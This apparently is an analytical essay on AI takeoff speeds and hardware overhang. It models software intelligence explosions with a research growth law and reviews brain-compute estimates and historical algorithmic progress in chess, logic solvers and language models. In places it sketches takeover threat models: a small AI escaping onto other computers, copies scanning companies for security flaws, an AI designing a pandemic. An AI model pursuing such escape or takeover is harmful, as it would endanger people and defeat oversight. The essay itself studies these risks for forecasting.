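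A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* takes a middle position, expecting software alone to improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before slow and expensive hardware changes become necessary. The commenter's central guess is a hundredfold improvement over six to twelve months, whereas some stories of sudden doom involve more than a ten-thousandfold improvement in a few days. A hundredfold gain in a year would still be a very fast takeoff by most standards.

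Even if Moof is right at first, AI might not always need expensive hardware. One reply to the post imagines a villain putting the code for a murderous AI online. Initially, only a handful of large firms have enough hardware to run it, and they either refuse or keep it isolated. As chips get cheaper, more people can afford to run it, and eventually someone does. Cheaper hardware can thus produce a dangerous small AI even if the algorithm never improves.

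### A law of growth

How quickly easy improvements run out is central to the dispute between Foom and Moof, and economists have a standard equation for it. Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how technology grows when ideas get harder to find. As Ord explains, researchers have recently adapted it to AI. In terms of the growth rate of software, it is

g = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A, L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.5. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A reduces the growth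 rate to about 71% of what it was.

Once AI does the research as well as people do, the supply of labour is A × C, and the law becomes

g = k × (AC)^λ × A^(−β)

A now appears twice, because better software both adds researchers and leaves less for them to discover. Suppose A doubles on fixed hardware. Labour must then increase by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep the growth rate constant. The better software doubles labour, which is more than enough if λ is greater than β and too little if λ is smaller.

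The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to software research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* states that progress accelerates if and only if r is greater than 1. In that case, better software can drive an explosion without new chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.

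### Two systems at the same threshold

We can use this law to test the claim that a small AI at T is as dangerous as a large one. The comparison below is an original derivation from it, not a published result.

The large system runs the old program from the earlier example, which has an A of 1, on 1,000 chips. The small system runs the new program, which has an A of 1,000, on one chip. If T is 1,000, both systems are exactly at the threshold.

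The term (AC)^λ is the same for both systems, so they differ only in A^(−β), which is smaller for the small system by a factor of 1000^β. The small system therefore improves more slowly than the large one if it stays on its own machine. Both do the same amount of research, but the small system has already used up a thousandfold improvement that the large one still has ahead of it.

Suppose someone copies the small system's program to the large machine. The program now has 1,000 times as much hardware, which multiplies its growth rate by 1000^λ. It improves 1000^(λ−β) times as fast as the large system's original program. This is faster only if λ is greater than β, which means r exceeds 1.

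The table gives the results for λ = 0.6 and two possible values of β. The large system's growth rate is set at 1.

| System | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Large system | 1 | 1 |
| Small system on its own machine | about 1/32 | about 1/178 |
| Small system's program on the large machine | about 2 | about 0.35 |

Suppose the large system's efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a month. At the corresponding rates, the small system on its own chip would take about two and a half years to double its efficiency if r is 1.2, and about fifteen years if r is 0.8. On the large machine, the same program would take about two weeks if r is 1.2, and about twelve weeks if r is 0.8.

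Meanwhile, the large system keeps improving. If r is 1.2, it matches the small system's thousandfold advantage in about seven months, while the small system improves by only 17%. If r is 0.8, catching up takes about seventeen months, and the small system improves by 7%. After that, the large system has a program about as good as the small one's and 1,000 times as much hardware.

This is a serious problem for premise 4. Even if both systems reach T on the same day, the small one may be decades further from an explosion. In the model with r at 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after about 14 months on the large machine and 38 years on the small one. Efficiency can't really become infinite, but the comparison shows how different the timescales are. The owner of the small machine would have plenty of time to notice that something was happening, but the owner of the large one might not.

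The small AI is most dangerous when its program gets onto a large machine. The AI might escape and take over other computers, as in Yudkowsky's story, or a company with a large data centre might steal the program or buy it.

Part of this danger doesn't depend on r. As soon as the program is on the large machine, its owner can run 1,000 copies instead of one, or use some of the hardware to make each copy faster. If λ is 0.6, 1,000 copies speed up research by a factor of only about 63, because many of them duplicate each other's work. A single copy running 1,000 times as fast would waste less effort, if the hardware allowed it. Other tasks are easier to divide among copies. A thousand copies that each look for security flaws in a different company's computers might do close to a thousand times as much damage as one.

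The value of r determines how progress continues after this jump. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before it if r is 1.2, and about 11% more if r is 0.8. An overhang can therefore produce a sudden jump followed by slowing progress. Sandberg's late takeoff would start suddenly in either case, but on fixed hardware it would keep accelerating only if r were above 1.

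The difference between these outcomes comes from a modest change in β, from 0.5 to 0.75. Ord warns that such feedback loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near the borderline, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. The outcome will therefore be very hard to predict if the true value of r is anywhere near 1.

### Experiments, training and limits

The model includes the number of researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. An AI on one chip has a thousandth as many chips for testing its ideas as the large system. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of calculation, the small system is even slower than the table suggests. But Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically reduced the calculation experiments need. If that amount falls by the same factor that A rises, the small system can run as many experiments as the large one.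 How well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments is a separate empirical question.

Training also takes time, and Forethought lists this as a major obstacle because each new generation of AI could take months to train. The model instead assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

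Ord thinks the generation time will probably reach a minimum. AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but improvements to training take months and new chip-making technology takes decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over from people, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. He adds that AI could be dangerous without explosive growth. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

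Software efficiency may also have a limit. Forethought's model assumes that returns get worse as software approaches such a limit. This would slow the small system more, since it starts closer to the limit. If the best possible program is 10,000 times as efficient as the large system's, the large system can improve 10,000-fold, but the small one only tenfold.

A single threshold also leaves out what happens before AI reaches it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can readily do 20% of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2022. This fits Christiano's expectation that weaker AIs will already have sped up research by the time any system reaches T.

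### Efficiency, capability and new designs

In the model, a more efficient AI supplies more labour of the same quality. Forethought distinguishes efficiency improvements, which let AI do about the same things with less compute, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or do them better. The two overlap, because a company can use the compute it saves through more efficient training to build a larger and more capable model. For example, GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense, but GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, could hold a coherent conversation and write working code.

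Moving the small system's program to a large machine might therefore do more than provide 1,000 equal workers. The machine's owner could use the hardware to train a more intelligent successor, which might find improvements that no number of the original copies would have found. Ord calls models of this kind something of a lower bound because AI could always choose to work on its own intelligence too, so the figures for the large machine look too low. This possibility helps a small system less if it can't move, because it lacks the hardware to train a larger successor.

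The most important assumption is that the small system has used up the easy improvements. This is reasonable if its program is the old one made efficient by thousands of small refinements, because few easy ones would be left. But the program could be an entirely new design that was 1,000 times as efficient from the start. Nobody would have refined it yet, so it might have easy improvements of its own. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes seriously a scenario in which powerful AI comes from such a design.

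In the most extreme version, the new design has as many easy improvements left as the old one, so the small system improves exactly as fast on its single chip as the large one does. On the large machine, the new program would improve about 63 times as fast as the old one, whether r was above or below 1. If the old program's efficiency was doubling every month, the new program's would at first double about every twelve hours, unless training or experiments slowed it down.

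This case is much more favourable to the small-AI argument and much more frightening. Sandberg's worry about a late breakthrough fits it well, since a single missing idea could give researchers both a new design and a large overhang. The LessWrong post's argument for Moof is weakest here, because years of work on making an AI as clever as a dog would use up the easy improvements to that design, but not necessarily to a different one.

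## What the human brain shows about the hardware needed

The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, and it runs on about 20 watts. It is therefore the best evidence for premise 3, the claim that better algorithms can replace compute until an AI fits on a small machine. The number of chips needed to match a brain matters more than their power use, because even a computer that drew 1,000 times as much power as a brain would use only about $2 of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Estimates of how many chips it would take differ by a factor of thousands.

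### From the retina to the whole brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because researchers understood the retina's job well enough to compare it with a computer program. The retina sends signals along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so Moravec calculated that a computer would need 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

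The weakest step is the last, which assumes that every piece of brain tissue does as much calculation as a piece of retina the same size. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and got 10^13. He also checked his later figure against Deep Blue, which ran at about a thirtieth of the speed that figure implied when it beat Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check shows only that his estimate isn't absurd.

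Moravec's forecast for hardware has held up well. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2020 or 2030. By January 2023 a gaming graphics card could do eight times as many. Nobody has yet made such a card do everything a brain does, so either his estimate is too low or people still don't know the right program.

### Counting synapses

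*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a much more thorough estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One of them, the mechanistic method, estimates how much calculation is needed to reproduce the brain's signalling. Neurons signal with electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass to other neurons through connections called synapses. The method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one handles per second and by the calculation each spike requires, which gives a figure for the whole brain.

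Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, used the same method with lower numbers. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, here an AI that can do science as well as John von Neumann.)

| Step | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably nearer 0.1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
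| FLOP per second for the brain | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

Carlsmith concluded in his summary for Open Philanthropy, his employer, that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain. Byrnes prefers the lower count of synapses because he traced the higher one to an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded up several times. He settles on one FLOP per spike because, on one plausible account, cortical neurons perform only simple logical operations on their inputs.

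Byrnes also argues that an AI needn't imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Likewise, a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip. Byrnes guesses that this would cut the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. He therefore considers 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound.

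That is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second of Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming card mentioned above. Byrnes put the chance that one gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AI at human speed at 75%. His estimate assumes three years of work on efficiency after people widely know how to build such an AI, so it isn't a prediction about the first one. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, thousands of times the card's speed, even though that question required a less capable AI.

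Yudkowsky's estimate is much lower. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he says that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that he wouldn't be surprised if humans eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. He repeats the objection that a 286 is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a live video, and adds that it can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

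The claim about the 1995 computer is harder to rule out, but it requires an enormous gain in efficiency. Moravec recalls that expensive workstations reached about 10^8 instructions per second in the mid-1990s, a millionth of his figure for the brain. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether people would need a hundred years or a thousand to get close to the limit of what is possible. So even if he is right about that limit, we can infer little from it about the next few decades.

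Christiano has given a better reason to think that the brain's computing power isn't the minimum needed. He noted in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. Byrnes estimates that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought a brain no cleverer than a crow's could conceivably outcompete people at science if it were designed for the task. Evolution had almost no time to adapt human brains to science, so they may be quite bad at it. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and science may need much more of what a human brain does.

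### Memory and the movement of data

Counting FLOP leaves out the time a computer spends moving data. A graphics card has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them. Each second, the RTX 4090 can do almost 10^14 calculations but fetch only about 10^12 bytes. The brain mostly avoids this problem because its synapses both store information and take part in the calculation.

Byrnes replies that people don't know enough for this to matter. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts. GPT-3 would fit into about 100 gigabytes if compressed, and he thinks it contains about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. By these estimates, that tenth of the cortex holds about one gigabyte and the whole cortex about ten gigabytes. The card could read ten gigabytes 100 times a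 second, which he thinks is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought.

Byrnes corrected this argument in June 2024. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. These alone might take up three gigabytes or more, so Byrnes raised his limit for the whole brain to 100 gigabytes. He also conceded that he had confused the useful information in a brain with its storage capacity. A learning system may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses, in case one of them turns out to be right.

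Byrnes kept his 75% estimate because he had already allowed for errors of this size. But the correction weakens the case for a single card more than he suggests. The information would take up 100 gigabytes, so it would no longer fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card could read all of it only ten times a second.

His critics think much more hardware is needed. One commenter points out that graphics cards reach their advertised speeds only when multiplying large, densely filled grids of numbers, while in the brain most possible connections are missing. If the card has to fetch about one byte for each operation, a brain with 10^14 synapses needs 100 cards. Another critic, an engineer who works on AI chips, assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections and estimated that 960 data-centre chips would be needed, costing perhaps $50 million in total.

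Both calculations assume copying the brain's circuit connection by connection, which Byrnes thinks is unnecessary. Programs that recognise images, produce speech or control robots use 100 to 100,000 times less memory than the engineer's 68 terabytes. That is a reasonable reply, but none of those programs matches a whole brain. Another commenter objects that Byrnes's comparison with GPT-3 assumes what he needs to show, because nobody knows how much capacity human-level language requires.

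Even the critics' figures are small by the standards of leading AI companies. If the critics are right, the "small" machine in the argument is a room full of chips that a medium-sized company could afford, while on Byrnes's estimate it could be a computer in someone's home. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to control who can run such an AI, but on either estimate the brain is an example of general intelligence running on fairly modest hardware.

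### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already close to as efficient as it can be. If so, clever programming is unlikely to bring the hardware needed far below the brain's level. In *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* he adds that good programmers have quickly reached the limits of each generation of hardware. Even a clever engineer, for example, is unlikely to get a modern video game engine running on a 1970s Atari console.

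Some people argue from physics that the brain is efficient. They would be surprised if evolution had not come within a factor of about 100 of the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Byrnes disagrees. A nerve fibre spends energy all along its length just to carry a signal, which involves no unavoidable computation. Carlsmith notes that a typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the Landauer limit. For the brain to be near the limit, each spike would have to accomplish the equivalent of millions of FLOP, and Byrnes doubts that any does.

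The physical argument is also about a different question from premise 3, because a brain could use almost the least possible energy for each operation and still perform far more operations than a task requires. A well-made pocket calculator is efficient in this sense even if its owner adds numbers she didn't need to add.

Byrnes tries to compare the brain's operations directly with GPT-3's. If the language areas are a tenth of the cortex and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, they use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. GPT-3 uses about a tenth of that to process one piece of text and learn from it. This weakly suggests that the brain is not at the limit of efficiency, but treating one step of GPT-3 as equal to one human thought is very speculative. Cannell's Atari example counts against the strongest form of premise 3, that algorithms can replace hardware without limit. Every task requires some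 minimum amount of hardware, and we don't know the minimum for general intelligence.

### Childhood and evolution

The brain runs on 20 watts, but it takes about twenty years of learning to produce a competent engineer. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP per second, those twenty years come to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The research group Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, about 300 times as much. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, also by Cannell, puts thirty years of human learning at between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. It adds that the brain moves a comparable number of bytes in that time, far more than any training run up to GPT-4 had moved.

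On these figures, training a human brain through childhood takes only twenty times as much computation as a year of the adult's work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, put the corresponding ratio for AI systems at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. Some people suggest that a brain with so much capacity would ideally learn for millions of years, and that human training stops early only because people die. Byrnes thinks there may be some truth in this but doubts that it is the main reason.

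Comparisons with the brain can overlook the much larger amount of computation that went into evolution's long search for its design, and engineers might have to repeat some of that search. Byrnes thinks they can avoid most of it. The human genome has to hold the instructions for building a brain, and it is small, so he expects a small team could work out the important details by trial and error. His opponents compare evolution to an enormous training run that filled the brain with finely adjusted machinery.

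A short set of instructions can still be very hard to find, just as a one-page proof may take mathematicians a century to discover. The small size of the human genome is therefore better evidence that an efficient program could be simple than that anyone will find it easily.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is similar in design to a chimpanzee's but about three times the size. In terms of effective compute, the algorithms (A) have changed little and the computing power (C) has tripled. Yet people build nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. One might conclude that a threshold lies between the two species, and that an AI could cross it after a modest increase in hardware.

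If that is right, tripling the hardware would make an enormous difference even with almost the same program, which would weaken the small-AI argument and be bad news for humanity. One commenter on Byrnes's work suggests that rats may already have all the basic ideas behind human intelligence. Building a bigger brain then required extra blood vessels and protection against brain cancer, but a programmer could change one number and buy more chips. On this view, the owner of the larger machine has a decisive advantage.

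An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, so size alone can't explain human intelligence. Small changes in design may have mattered more. If so, a good algorithm can make up for a lot of hardware. With only two species to compare, we can't separate the effects of size and design.

The comparison also exaggerates what one human brain can do. People had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented farming, and a person raised alone in a forest would not build a reactor. Byrnes emphasises that people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, which is good evidence of how flexible the design is. But it also fits Hanson's view that the threshold lies in culture, since human abilities grew enormously while the hardware stayed the same.

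### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes how a small AI might appear. He expects that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually find a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain. His main evidence is the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Nobody knows how the cortex works, but because it does work, there must be at least one powerful learning method that AI researchers haven't found.

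He thinks a single gaming card could train such an AI from scratch as well as run it, though training might take many months. This forecast depends on the brain-like method needing much less calculation than his upper bound for a twenty-year childhood, which would take one card about 24 years. He considers it more likely that training would use ten data-centre chips, and expects that to take perhaps a couple of weeks.

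Hardly anyone would notice the new method until shortly before it led to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that once it does anything impressive, researchers will need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, and that this will take between zero and two years. In his scenario, tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train a superintelligence, and a large hardware overhang would already exist. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, the same improvement takes millions of person-years.

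Recursive self-improvement plays little part in Byrnes's scenario. He argues that an AI good enough to transform AI research will already be good at everything else, so the critical step will have come earlier. The scenario therefore supports the fear that a small AI could be dangerous, but makes premise 1, the take-off threshold, much less important.

The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear so suddenly, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. He offers no argument in the essay for his view that language models can't get there first, saying only that we should find out quite soon.

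In the most detailed reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects weaker versions of the new method to come first, and developers to combine them with language models. These early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts, but companies with the biggest data centres would use them anyway. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

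Byrnes compared his new AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and other board games by playing against itself and needed little further work to go from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that this step still took 30 to 300 times as much compute. He adds that language models also rest on a simple idea that a 30-page guide could explain, but making them this good took years of research.

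Another commenter argues that evolution can build only on changes that are useful by themselves, so if the brain depends on twenty innovations, an AI with ten of them should already be useful, and the other ten could take years to find. Byrnes answers that language models may do everything such an AI can do, and do it better, so nobody would pay attention until the work was nearly complete. A third commenter supports Byrnes with the example of the steam engine. Inventors developed it gradually from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might see nothing happen until the last piece was in place.

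Some readers doubt that any major idea is missing. They note that several newer designs for language models perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets.

Greenblatt's reply seems stronger on timing. A new method can be valuable before it is efficient, so companies with huge data centres have good reason to adopt it early. Byrnes's scenario requires the method to stay unimpressive on any amount of hardware, then become superintelligent on very little. That could happen if all the method's parts depend on one another, but the brain gives us no particular reason to think they do.

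### Who would get there first

Byrnes argues that the first human-level AI need not come from a giant cluster. Researchers run far more experiments on small machines than on large ones, so a university group or a start-up might discover the new method needed and develop it with the hardware it already has. The cost of trying has also fallen. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Even so, he put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at only about 20% if progress with language models stalled. Byrnes guesses that the new method will take 5 to 25 years to discover.

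Large AIs might also come first and stop small ones from doing harm. Byrnes doubts that the large AIs' owners would manage this. He compares the problem to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which governments have failed to ban despite having many clever advisers. An AI that can design a pandemic can still do so even if a better AI exists elsewhere.

The brain shows that general intelligence can run on 20 watts and, on most estimates, on no more calculation than a roomful of modern chips can do. Engineers could in principle repeat this, but we can't infer from the brain when they will. Byrnes thinks that if his single card falls short by a factor of 1,000, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed one of the brain's important principles and made up for it with scale. In that case large systems would reach human level first, and their owners could use them to look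 for the missing principle.

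## How far better methods have cut the hardware needed

The history of software, unlike the brain, gives some idea of how quickly people can make programs more efficient. Many old programs still run, so researchers can limit a new program to an old machine's computing power and see how much hardware the better method saves.

### Chess on old and new machines

Chess suits this kind of test because programs have ratings, as human players do. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should outscore that opponent by about ten to one.

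In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that judge positions by human-written rules rather than a neural network. He limited how many positions it could examine, to simulate slower computers, and ran 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs. He then converted the results into the speeds of old processors. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, and an Intel 486, a home computer chip that went on sale in 1994, could run about 70 million. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

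Hippke repeated the experiment a year later with better measurements of speed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a home computer could have matched Kasparov in 1997, three years later than his first estimate of 1994. Ordinary home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better methods were equivalent to roughly ten years of progress in hardware.

Christiano concluded from Hippke's results that a team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner, Fritz, used. A 50-fold gain over twenty years is only about 22% a year. At that rate, the 1,000-fold advantage of the new program in the earlier example would take about 35 years of research.

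Modern hardware would have helped the 1995 team much more than modern methods, since it would have cut their spending on computing by far more than a factor of 1,000. But methods matter more if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015. Christiano thinks nobody could get a 1995 program to that level by adding hardware.

He explains the difference in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, where he offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a careful experiment. Programmers write for the machines they have, so some of their progress comes from methods that suit bigger machines, and the rest from methods that would help on any machine. A test on new hardware counts both kinds of progress, but a test on old hardware counts mainly the methods that help on any machine. The small-AI argument depends on those methods, so the 50-fold figure is the relevant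 one.

Hippke also tried the test on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good home processors became about eight times faster in those years, which would have closed only 30% to 50% of the gap. He tried to extend the comparison to the 1990s with a program called Rebel 6, but it lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, so the gap was too large to measure.

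### How much strength a small machine loses

People who follow computer chess often say that each doubling of computing power adds about 70 rating points. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing power went with 242 more points, or about 73 for each doubling. The figure for Go was almost identical. However, the programs also improved over those six decades, so better software may account for some of the 73 points.

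Hippke's second experiment avoids this problem because it uses one program throughout. Each row in the table has a sixteenth of the computing power of the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The program loses 97 points with the first sixteenfold cut in hardware and 899 with the last. A good program can run on much less hardware with little loss of strength, but each further cut weakens it more. Hippke saw the same pattern when he compared programs across the decades. Modern methods had less of an advantage on the slowest machines, because "you can't do very much, no matter what algorithm you have". He guessed that future chess programs would never reduce the hardware needed by more than a factor of 1,000.

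Neural networks seem harder to scale down to weak hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around one, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor. A larger network might not run on such a machine at all. This counts against premise 3, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

Thorstad cites chess as evidence of diminishing returns, and Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, argued in 2018 that the straight-line rise in chess ratings casts doubt on an intelligence explosion. But the rating scale is logarithmic, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Each doubling of computing power adds 73 points, which multiplies those odds by about 1.5. Nobody knows whether skill at designing AI behaves more like the rating or the odds.

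A 1994 computer could have run Stockfish 8, but somebody with only that computer would have struggled to develop it. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games on modern machines, which are much more powerful than the machine needed to run the finished program.

### Logic puzzles and a 43,000-fold gain

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, also tried old software on new machines, using programs that solve logic problems rather than play chess. Each problem is a long list of conditions, and the program must find out whether any combination of true and false answers satisfies all of them. The researchers used 200 problems, with a 15-minute limit for each. The table shows how many problems each group of programs solved.

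| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three programs from 1996 to 2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| Three programs from 2016 to 2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New programs on the old computer did slightly better than old programs on the new one, so twenty years of better methods helped at least as much as twenty years of better hardware. This supports premise 3. But the new programs solved about twice as many problems on the new computer as on the old one, while Grasp, one of the old programs, solved 73 problems on the 1999 machine and only 76 on the 2019 machine. A better method can therefore make extra hardware more useful, which helps the owner of the large machine.

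A well-known example of progress in algorithms comes from industrial planning. In 2010, scientists advising the US president reported that a planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 could be solved in about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and others have often used this example to argue that software improves faster than hardware.

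The number seems to come from a test that Bixby (2017) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. The problem was to plan production with about 1.6 million quantities to choose and 400,000 constraints on them. Bixby ran three versions of the same commercial software on one computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

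The test is real, but it covered one problem in an unusually successful field. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, criticise the president's advisers for generalising from it. They studied 113 families of textbook algorithms, with each family solving one kind of problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved enormously. For problems with a million items, only 30% of families had improved faster than hardware.

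The rapid progress also didn't last. Bixby reports little improvement since 2004 in linear programming, the type of problem in the famous example. There is also a selection effect, because people notice a field after it has improved. AI Impacts makes this point about mixed-integer programming, a related type of problem where some of the answers must be whole numbers.

Mixed-integer programming is still the strongest evidence for premise 3. On a set of 1,852 real problems, the software became 29,530 times faster between 1991 and 2008 with no change in hardware. According to Bixby, 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a doubling of speed every 13 months for 21 years, the fastest progress its authors knew of in any related field. Very large reductions in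 hardware are therefore possible, but they aren't typical. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms usually contributed at least half as much as better hardware, and at most about the same amount.

### Rates of progress in language models

Researchers usually measure progress in neural networks by how much computation it takes to train one to a fixed score. In 2012 a network called AlexNet drew wide attention by recognising objects in photographs. By 2019 researchers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times less computation.

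*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) applies this method to text, using results from more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Each model's score was how well it predicted the next word in a standard collection of text. The paper estimates that the training compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. The data were noisy, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 5 times a year.

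Later estimates are higher. In December 2025 Epoch put the gain at about 6 times a year, again with wide uncertainty. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for what he called catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the computing power needed to match an earlier model's performance.

These differences matter a great deal to the small-AI argument. A 1,000-fold reduction in training compute would take a little over six years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, slightly less than four years at 6-fold, and between 20 and 30 months at 16- to 60-fold.

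Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues counted only improvements in predicting text. Since then, developers have made models much more useful by training them further on good answers, human preferences and problems with checkable solutions. A small model with this extra training can beat a much larger one without it on tests of mathematics or coding, so an estimate of the hardware saved will be higher if it is based on such tests.

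Catch-up progress should also be faster than progress at the frontier. A developer catching up knows that the goal is possible and can often train on text that a leading model wrote. When they do, the reduction in compute depends partly on someone else's large model. The rate of 60 times a year therefore shouldn't be applied to a lone researcher trying to reduce the compute needed for something nobody has done before.

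### Improvements that work only at large scale

All these rates assume that a better method is better by the same factor on every machine. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found it badly wrong.

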